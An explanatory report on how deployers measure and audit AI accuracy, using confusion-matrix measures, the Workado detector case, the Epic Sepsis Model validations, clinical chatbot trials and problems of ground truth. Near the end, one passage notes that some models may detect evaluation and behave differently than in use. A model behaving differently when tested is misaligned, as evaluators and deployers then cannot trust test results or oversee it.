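# Measuring the Accuracy of AI Systems Where They Are Used, and Auditing the Measurement

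## What accuracy in the operating context means

The accuracy of an AI system in its operating context is how often, and in what ways, its outputs are right on the cases an organisation gives it in its own work. This can differ greatly from the accuracy its maker measured before selling it. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as more than 98% accurate across all types of text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the detector's underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. It was right about 53% of the time on AI-generated non-academic text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Workado settled, and the FTC has since approved a final order that bars the company from advertising accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

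An AI system consists of a model together with its inputs, its settings, its interface and the procedure in which people use its outputs. The developer is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The operating context consists of the deployer's cases, data, users and workflow, and the consequences of a mistake.

The settings belong in the definition because they can change the results a great deal. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which large language models (LLMs) drafted clinical notes from 25 mock consultations, using 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. One combination produced 4 seriously misleading fabrications, while another, which first broke the conversation into short facts and then wrote the note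 from them, produced 25.

### Counting right and wrong outputs

Many AI systems sort cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and honest tax returns. An evaluator scores such a system by comparing each output with the ground truth, which is the answer the evaluator treats as correct, though experts often dispute it. Each comparison has four possible outcomes. In the tax example, a true positive (TP) is a fraudulent return that the system flags, and a false positive (FP) is an honest return that it flags. A true negative (TN) is an honest return that it does not flag, and a false negative (FN) is a fraudulent return that it does not flag.

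Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, worked through 32 measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They used data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. With a cut-off at a 10% probability, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 had a benign one. The common measures can be calculated from these four counts.

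| Measure | Plain meaning | Formula | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of real cases that the system catches | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 414 ÷ 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves alone | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 296 ÷ 460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | Share of alerts that are right | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 414 ÷ 578 = 72% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of non-alerts that are right | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 296 ÷ 316 = 94% |
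| Overall accuracy | Share of all outputs that are right | (TP + TN) ÷ all cases | 710 ÷ 894 = 79% |

Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true answer, which nobody knows when the system is used. A doctor looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the positive predictive value.

All five figures depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but also leads to extensive surgery for more women with benign tumours. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the cut-off should be chosen by weighing these consequences. A cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. When asked about ADNEX, clinicians from different countries settled on a range of cut-offs from 5% to 40%. Two hospitals can therefore get different sensitivities from the same model on similar patients, only because they weigh the harms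 differently and choose different cut-offs.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not use a cut-off. It is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% cut-off, and all of them would be directed away from surgery that some need. According to Van Calster and colleagues, there is no AUC above which a model can be called "useful".

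Calibration measures whether the stated probabilities match what happens, which the AUC does not. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 have the disease. The simplest check is to divide the number of actual cases by the sum of the model's probabilities. ADNEX ranked the women well but understated their risk. Its ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.

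When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities to fit these patients, sensitivity improved but overall accuracy got worse. Overall accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, so it can fall even when fewer cancers are missed.

### The same system on 10,000 cases

Accuracy in use depends as much on how rare the real cases are as on the quality of the system. Suppose a tax office screens 10,000 returns a year for fraud, using a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In one year 20% of the returns are fraudulent, and in another 2% are.

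| | 20% real cases | 2% real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 2,000 | 200 |
| Caught | 1,600 | 160 |
| Missed | 400 | 40 |
| False alarms | 800 | 980 |
| Correctly left alone | 7,200 | 8,820 |
| Alerts that are right | 1,600 of 2,400 = 67% | 160 of 1,140 = 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 89.8% |
| Overall accuracy of a system that never alerts | 80% | 98% |

In the second year six out of seven alerts are wrong, and yet overall accuracy has gone up. The reason lies in the formula. If *p* is the share of real cases, then

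overall accuracy = sensitivity × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*).

As *p* shrinks, the result slides towards the specificity, here 90%. The share of correct alerts behaves quite differently:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When fraud is rare, false alarms from the large honest majority far outnumber the true ones. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that predictive values change with the prevalence of a disease, and that a model that puts every patient in the majority class can score high accuracy with no clinical value. The calculation also slightly overstates the system's performance, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, while in practice they often change from one place to another too.

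A system with a 14% hit rate may still be worth using. Van Calster and colleagues recommend measuring net benefit, which weights false positives by their relative harm, subtracts them from the true positives, and divides the result by the number of cases. Suppose the tax office would accept nine needless investigations for each fraud it finds. Each false alarm then counts as a ninth of a fraud found, and the system's net benefit is 160 − 980/9, or about 51 frauds found per 10,000 returns. A system that never alerts has a net benefit of zero, even though it is 98% accurate. But if the office would accept only four needless investigations per fraud, the result is 160 − 980/4 = −85, and it would do better without the system. A deployer has to choose this ratio itself, because a vendor's accuracy figure does not include it.

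The 53% figure for Workado's detector covers text written by AI programs, so it is closer to a sensitivity than to an overall accuracy. The FTC's notice doesn't report how often the detector mislabeled human writing as AI-generated, an error that for many users would be worse than missing AI-written text.

### Accuracy of generated text

When a system writes summaries or letters, evaluators look for content that it invented, got wrong or left out, because there is no single yes-or-no answer to score. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, calls these errors hallucinations, inaccuracies and omissions. Other researchers count inaccuracies as hallucinations.

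Some of the measures for sorting tasks also apply to summaries. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), a study of how LLMs compile medication lists from patient records, treats invented content as a failure of precision and missing content as a failure of recall. For a summary, precision is the share of its statements that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's relevant facts that the summary includes. Specificity has no useful counterpart, because a summary rightly leaves out an unlimited number of things.

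Wrong content can be hard to spot because it resembles the truth. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces instructions for an AI reviewer of clinical notes. Examples of errors in the instructions include asserting a symptom the patient denied, recording nausea when the patient reported dizziness, and attributing an uncle's illness to the father. The reviewer must ask whether a clinician would form "a meaningfully different understanding of the patient" from the note. This is a good question for wrong and invented content, but the instructions have the reviewer go through what is in the note, so the reviewer can easily miss facts the note omits.

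Such omissions are common. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, two clinicians checked every sentence, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They found inventions, including wrong negations, in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions of 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages have different denominators, so they should not be added or compared directly. Counts per note are more informative. The reviewers classed 84 inventions and 286 omissions as major, meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Over 450 notes, that is roughly one major invention for every five notes and two major omissions for every three. The figures pool all 18 versions, including ones that the team rejected, so they do not predict the error rate of a finished product. Notes by human clinicians also contain mistakes, and Asgari and colleagues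 cite estimates of at least one error and four omissions per note.

Weighting errors by consequence matters more for text than for yes-or-no outputs, because a document can contain many trivial errors and a single dangerous one. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a summary that reported a patient's blood pressure as normal on a day when the systolic reading was abnormally high. A method that scores text by its similarity to the source could have passed this summary because it was on topic and read well.

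Vendors also advertise error rates for generated text, which are harder to interpret than a plain accuracy figure. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that drafts clinical notes, claimed a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" one below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). To use it, a hospital would have to know what makes an error "severe" and whether the 100,000 are sentences, notes or patients. The Texas attorney general called the figures likely inaccurate, and the company denied any wrongdoing. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, so they offer little to check such claims against.

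### Statistical accuracy and the accuracy of personal data

In data protection law, "accuracy" has another meaning, and a deployer can satisfy one sense while failing the other. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes them in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). Statistical accuracy is how often an AI system gives the correct answer, measured against correctly labelled test data. The accuracy principle requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal data it holds are not incorrect or misleading about any matter of fact, and to correct or delete them if they are.

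When a lender's system marks a customer as likely to default, statistical accuracy is how often customers with that mark do default, while the accuracy principle concerns what this one customer's file says. If the file presents the mark as a fact about the customer, it may mislead even when the system is right nine times out of ten. The ICO's remedy is to record such outputs as statistically informed guesses, along with where the data came from and which system made the inference. Anyone a wrong inference may affect can ask the organisation to add information that counters it.

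The ICO asks for an AI system to be "sufficiently statistically accurate" for its purpose, and ties this to the principle that organisations must handle personal data fairly. The law does not require the system to be right every time. The ICO also regards the simple percentage of correct answers as a poor guide to performance. If 90% of the emails reaching an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message.

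The ICO advises deployers that buy their systems to examine and test the vendor's claims as part of procurement. This guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and the ICO plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Linkomies reports in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*.

### Who tests, on which cases, when and for whom

People use "testing", "validation", "monitoring" and "audit" loosely, so a vendor can truthfully call a system "validated" when nobody has tried it on any of the buyer's cases. The activities differ as follows.

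| Activity | Who does it | On which cases | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark testing | Usually the developer or researchers | A fixed set of test cases, the same for every system | Mostly before release | Developers, researchers and buyers comparing systems |
| Local validation | The deployer, or someone working for it | The deployer's own cases | Before the deployer relies on the system | The deployer, deciding whether and how to use it |
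| Monitoring | The deployer, the developer or both | Cases from actual use | Repeatedly, once the system is in use | The people responsible for running it |
| Internal evaluation | The developer or deployer, or a contractor under its control | Any of these | At any stage | The organisation's own management |
| External audit | A party independent of both | Any of these, or records of earlier tests, examined against stated criteria | At any stage | Regulators, customers or the public, who hold the organisation to account |

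The rows overlap. A hospital that tests a system on last year's scans is doing local validation, and also internal evaluation, because it controls the work. A consultant's evaluation is internal if the vendor pays for it and can withhold the report, regardless of how the report is labeled.

Benchmarks are cheap and make systems comparable. In announcing its draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but concedes that benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real use. They also note that many AI systems can give different outputs to the same input, so a single pass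 through the test cases may not show how a system usually behaves.

Local validation addresses the first of these limits by using the deployer's cases. Medical statisticians use a similar pair of terms that is easy to confuse with the ones above. Van Calster and colleagues call a test "internal validation" when its data come from the same population as the development data, and "external validation" when they come from another place, time or setting. Both terms describe the source of the data, regardless of who runs the test. A developer can therefore control every part of an external validation, and the patients in it may still differ from those at the hospital that buys the system.

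Even a careful local validation goes out of date because of drift. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, that can alter accuracy. One example from the ICO is a system that scores applicants for a job whose required skills change every two years. The ICO wants organisations to monitor more often where a wrong output could affect people more.

An external audit adds independence, which gives outsiders a reason to believe the result. The alternative is self-attestation, where the buyer accepts, without evidence, a vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement. The Texas settlement gave Pieces a choice between these two kinds of assurance. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company could either explain clearly what its metrics meant or have a third-party auditor substantiate them. With only an explanation, a hospital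 would know what the vendor had counted but would still have to trust the vendor's count.

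## Why accuracy changes between the test and the place of use

Five things can make an AI system's accuracy fall, or sometimes rise, between the developer's test and the deployer's work. The deployer may have a different mix of cases. Its equipment, records or language may give the system different inputs for the same kind of case. The cut-off for an alert may suit another organisation's conditions but not the deployer's. The people who use the system may leave out information, ignore the output or trust it too much. Finally, any of these conditions, or the system itself, can change after the test. Most real failures involve several of these causes at once.

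### A different mix of cases

A developer trains a model to separate the groups in a set of examples, and the model comes to rely on whatever features tell those examples apart. Its accuracy carries over to a deployer whose cases have the same features. Where those features are absent or indicate something else, the model makes errors that it did not make in the test. It also does worse where difficult cases are more common. Both effects change the model's sensitivity and specificity. They add to the effect of real cases being rarer, which lowers the share of alerts that are correct even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

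Workado's detector of AI-written text went wrong because customers' text differed from the training examples, both in the kind of writing and in the program that produced it. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), Workado had not built or trained the model it sold. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They trained it on research abstracts, half written by human researchers and half by ChatGPT. Workado offered it mainly for checking marketing copy and other plain-language text, and promoted it for text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT.

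The model was trained only to distinguish ChatGPT's abstracts from researchers' abstracts. Advertising copy differs from abstracts in vocabulary, sentence length and tone, whoever writes it, so it probably lacks many of the clues that worked on abstracts.

The students had tested the model on both academic and non-academic text and published the results. Workado advertised the academic figure, 98.3%. On non-academic text, the best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts, which the FTC rounded to 53%. If both figures come from the same test and half the texts in it were human-written, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts. It would then mostly err by missing AI text, and would fairly rarely mistake human writing for AI.

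A better test of the product was therefore available before anyone bought it. But customers had little reason to look for one, because Workado told them the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

### Different equipment, records or language

Two organisations can serve similar people and still give an AI system different data about them. One hospital's scanner produces grainier images than another's, or its staff order a blood test later, or its clerks use a different code for the same illness. The model cannot distinguish these differences from differences between patients, so its score changes for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

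Language can also differ between the test and the place of use. Researchers often test medical chatbots on case descriptions written by clinicians, who include the important facts and use the proper terms. A patient may instead type "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", the opening message of a test case in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). This patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which makes the vomiting an emergency, but mentions neither fact in the first message.

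The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case in which records mattered. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes.

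Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The records covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) but still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

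According to the University of Michigan, Singh traced the gap to Epic's records. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals apply differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. The model could then get credit for predicting what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and removed scores from after the clinician had intervened. The two sides defined the start of sepsis differently, and Singh didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating. The Michigan figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to catch the cases its doctors miss.

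Outside tests of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covered five of Epic's models, including ones for readmission and missed appointments, and found that AUCs in outside tests were lower than Epic's own and varied widely.

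### A threshold set for other conditions

A cut-off that works well in one organisation can fail in another for two reasons. The scores may run higher or lower on the new cases, so the same cut-off flags a different share of them. Or the scores may be the same, but the new organisation has fewer people to follow up alerts or loses more from a missed case. A deployer that copies a cut-off from a manual or another customer is assuming that its scores, staffing and losses are similar to those the cut-off was chosen for.

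Epic's reply to the Michigan study focused on thresholds. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, according to the company, the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. Epic said that attending doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold, and that each health system had to set its own. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

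Epic was right that the number of alerts depends on the threshold and that customers have to choose it. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms at Michigan, but the model already caught only a third of the sepsis cases and would then have caught even fewer. The threshold used at Michigan, a score of 6, was also within the range Epic recommended.

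The suitable threshold for the later version of the model can vary widely between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's.

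### A later version that held up

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can adjust it with data on its own past patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Outside researchers tested it in an emergency department in 2025. Wong and colleagues later followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had just switched to the second version.

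| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

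The new version's AUC was just below Epic's range at Michigan, within it in Oregon and above it at the other two health systems. The old version ran silently on the same patients, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site and threshold. A developer's claim can therefore hold where the system is used. But all four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how accurate it would be at a hospital that skips this step.

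The differences between the sites fit the first two mechanisms. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, whose patients are more complex. More of their sepsis cases began after admission, and such cases are harder to predict. Inputs also differ because some hospitals can run blood counts faster than others. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

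Over a 12-hour horizon, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate.

The accuracy a nurse sees can also be lower than a good AUC suggests. The AUCs in the table were calculated by counting each hospital visit once, so a high score at any point before sepsis began counts in the model's favor. A nurse has to judge each score as it comes. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed at any time in the stay, the AUCs were lower, from 0.72 to 0.83.

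By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### People who withhold, ignore or over-trust

In most tests, the system receives complete information and the tester scores its answer directly. In use, a person decides what to enter, reads the answer and decides what to do, and can go wrong at each step. Staff who find that seven out of eight alerts are false may stop looking at them and miss the real one. Other users accept a wrong answer because it looks well supported. In both cases, the people and the system together are less accurate than the system's outputs alone.

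Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford measured this loss of accuracy in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants identified the likely condition and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used a search engine or any other method they would normally use.

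LLMs working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Participants often left out details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading information. Small differences in wording also led to very different answers (University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026), and many replies mixed good and bad advice that users couldn't tell apart. When two users asked about what was in fact a brain bleed, a model told one to seek immediate help and the other to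 rest in a quiet room (AAP's *Not a real doctor*).

Most of the 60-point loss in identifying conditions arose in the interaction between the person and the model, since the models could name the condition when given the full facts. The models' errors explain part of the poor choices of action, because the models chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases when tested without users. The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too ill or frightened to try.

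All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. Hua and colleagues came closest to repeating the trial with newer models, but they used scripted and simulated patients instead of members of the public. In July 2026 they gave four vague opening complaints to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. When patients revealed unsafe plans, such as going to sleep despite the symptoms, the models corrected them in 8 of 9 cases, but a patient who closed the chat after the first reply would have missed the correction. The experiment was small, with one run per case, but it suggests the same weakness as the Oxford trial, which is that the models do not reliably ask for information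 that users leave out.

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies when clinicians wrote the case descriptions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated their study on five recent models and found them 6.4 percentage points more accurate when the messages were written in a patient's style. Some failures arose because the test forced the model to choose between options A, B, C and D. The paper concludes only that the format of a test affects its result, not that natural conversation solves the problem.

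Trained users can become more accurate with a model's help and still trust it too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among doctors.

### Change over time

A system's accuracy can drift because the world around it changes. When a new disease spreads, a tax rule changes or a hospital redesigns its forms, the old relationship between the inputs and the right answer no longer holds. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that users also find new purposes for a system after its release. No earlier test covers those purposes.

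Language models have this problem when medical advice changes. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models on revised medical knowledge. All of them recognised the revisions more often than they fully applied them. The gap was 20.1 percentage points even for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a deployer only asks a chatbot whether it has the latest guideline, the chatbot may therefore answer correctly and still base its recommendations partly on the old one.

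A system can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. The clinical definition that Wong and colleagues used counts a patient as infected only if the record shows both. The alert can then help create the evidence that it was right, which raises measured accuracy without improving the predictions. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found that sepsis rates stayed in line with historical ones after the switch, which makes a large effect at their sites less likely.

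Finally, the vendor can replace the model, sometimes without changing its name. For example, Hua and colleagues tested OpenAI's "chat-latest", a label that points to whichever model the company currently assigns to it. A deployer that validates "chat-latest" in July may be using a model it has not tested in September.

A newer model can be less accurate at the deployer's task. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to each of the 22 ChatGPT models then available, ten times each. The models had to decide whether the patient needed emergency care, ordinary care or only self-care. The older o1-mini was the most accurate, at 74%, and the newer models showed no overall improvement, although some were better at recognising self-care cases. An organisation that had upgraded from o1-mini to one of its successors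 would have lost accuracy on this task. Epic's customers, by contrast, gained accuracy when they moved to the second version. In both cases, the deployer could find out whether accuracy had risen or fallen only by testing on the task itself.

### Would stronger models make local testing unnecessary?

These failures involve a statistical model from 2018, a student project and chatbots from 2024. General models have since become stronger, and this will close part of the gap between test and use without any effort by deployers, though more for some mechanisms than for others.

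Better models help most with unfamiliar cases. Marketing copy would be closer to the training data of a general model, which includes all kinds of writing, than it was to that of Workado's detector. The AUCs of Epic's second version also varied less between hospitals, with a range of 0.10 compared with 0.19 for the old version, but some of that improvement came from each hospital adjusting the new version with its own data. Better models still make more errors on hard cases than on easy ones. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 gave the best answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but that all three models tested underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk situations. A service that mostly sees acute and high-risk patients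 should expect lower accuracy than the published average.

Stronger models cope better with misspellings, unusual formats and other languages, but they cannot use a blood count that the laboratory hasn't run. Whether inputs are missing or late depends on the deployer's procedures, and the deployer can often fix these problems more easily than the developer can work around them.

The threshold matters less as a model gets better at separating cases from non-cases, because fewer scores fall between the two groups. With a perfect ranking, a suitable threshold would produce no errors, though the deployer would still have to find it. Otherwise, the right threshold depends on how serious a missed case is and how many staff can respond, both of which vary by deployer.

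The effect of better models on users is harder to predict. A model that asks the right questions could recover much of the information the Oxford participants left out. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask questions before giving advice, the number of first replies that gave premature home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 to none. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication at the start. The deployer usually writes such instructions, so two organisations with the same model can get different results. A more accurate model may also make people less careful. If it is wrong once in a thousand answers, few users will keep checking, and the rare error is more likely to go unnoticed.

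Rapid progress makes change over time a bigger problem, because vendors replace their models more often and each replacement puts earlier local tests out of date. Stronger models may also be harder to test in advance. Some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and Rao and colleagues note the suspicion that these models then behave differently than they would in use. If so, a developer's test is a weaker guide to accuracy in use, and the deployer has more reason to measure accuracy on its own cases.

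## Deciding what counts as a correct output

A deployer needs the right answers to its own cases to measure an AI system's accuracy on them. Often it has only stand-ins, such as doctors' opinions, billing codes or police reports. An accuracy figure measures how often the system's outputs agree with whatever the evaluator chose as ground truth, so it can be no more trustworthy than that choice.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, while the answer key is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two match when both are right (85.5% of cases) or both are wrong (0.5%), so the system scores 86%. A second system that has learned to imitate the key, including its mistakes, scores 100% although it is right only 90% of the time. The less accurate system gets the higher score, and testing both on more cases would make the scores more precise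 but would not correct this error.

### Four kinds of ground truth

| Ground truth | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | A biopsy, or the patient's health a year later | Does not depend on anyone's opinion of the case at the time | Slow and expensive, and missing for many cases |
| Expert judgment | One radiologist's reading of a scan | Quick, and possible for almost any case | Another expert may disagree |
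| Expert consensus | The average or majority view of a panel | Evens out individual slips | Hides disagreement and keeps any error the experts share |
| Administrative record | A billing code or a police incident number | Already exists in large numbers | Staff created it for another purpose |

*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) explains that developers have a lot of freedom in choosing what counts as a correct output. For a cancer model, biopsies would give the firmest answer, but most patients never have one. The diagnosis in a patient's health record is much easier to get, but it may record only one doctor's opinion. In hiring, developers commonly count candidates as successful if they passed all the interviews. A system can predict that perfectly and still be poor at finding people who will do the job well, because it has learned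 what interviewers like.

The definition of a correct output can change the result as much as the model does. The first version of Epic's sepsis model scored better against billing codes than against the clinical definition that the Michigan researchers used.

### Five diagnostic tools at one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes an 11-month study in 2019 of the radiology department at a large US hospital, which the paper calls Urbanside. The study followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. One tool outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, another estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and a third sorted chest X-rays so that radiologists would see urgent cases first. The other two were for detecting breast cancer, one in mammograms and one in ultrasound images.

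The managers began with the published scores. Radiologists have used the AUC for decades to judge imaging equipment, and the managers treated it as shorthand for quality. Next they asked who had labelled the developers' test cases, and were reassured by the labellers' long experience and good qualifications. They then created their own labels and ran pilots.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' ground truth | Ground truth in the pilot |
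|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist revised and approved | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Chest X-ray | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
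| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |

The pilots disappointed the managers, and many of the results conflicted with the developers' claims. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues report the results mainly through managers' reactions, so it is hard to tell how far each tool fell short of its published score.

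It is also hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from the tools themselves. Hospitals use different atlases to judge bone age, so a tool that had learned one method would score lower when judged against radiologists trained in another. The pilots of the two breast tools mostly relied on a single radiologist for the ground truth, which is weaker than the biopsies and one-year follow-ups that the developers listed. A local test can therefore be less reliable than the vendor's, even though it uses the right patients. Results can also depend heavily on definitions. In the chest X-ray pilot, the managers relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases went to the top of the radiologists' list.

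The managers found that the people who labelled cases for the mammogram tool had worked without the patients' earlier images. The developers had withheld these images so that the humans and the tool would see the same thing. But radiologists consider it malpractice not to compare a new mammogram with earlier ones. The two publications differ on what these labels were for. The 2021 paper lists biopsies as the tool's ground truth, while the 2023 article describes a panel of radiologists who judged each case from a single mammogram. Either way, the headline result that the tool outperformed every expert in the study came from a comparison in which the experts could not work as they normally do.

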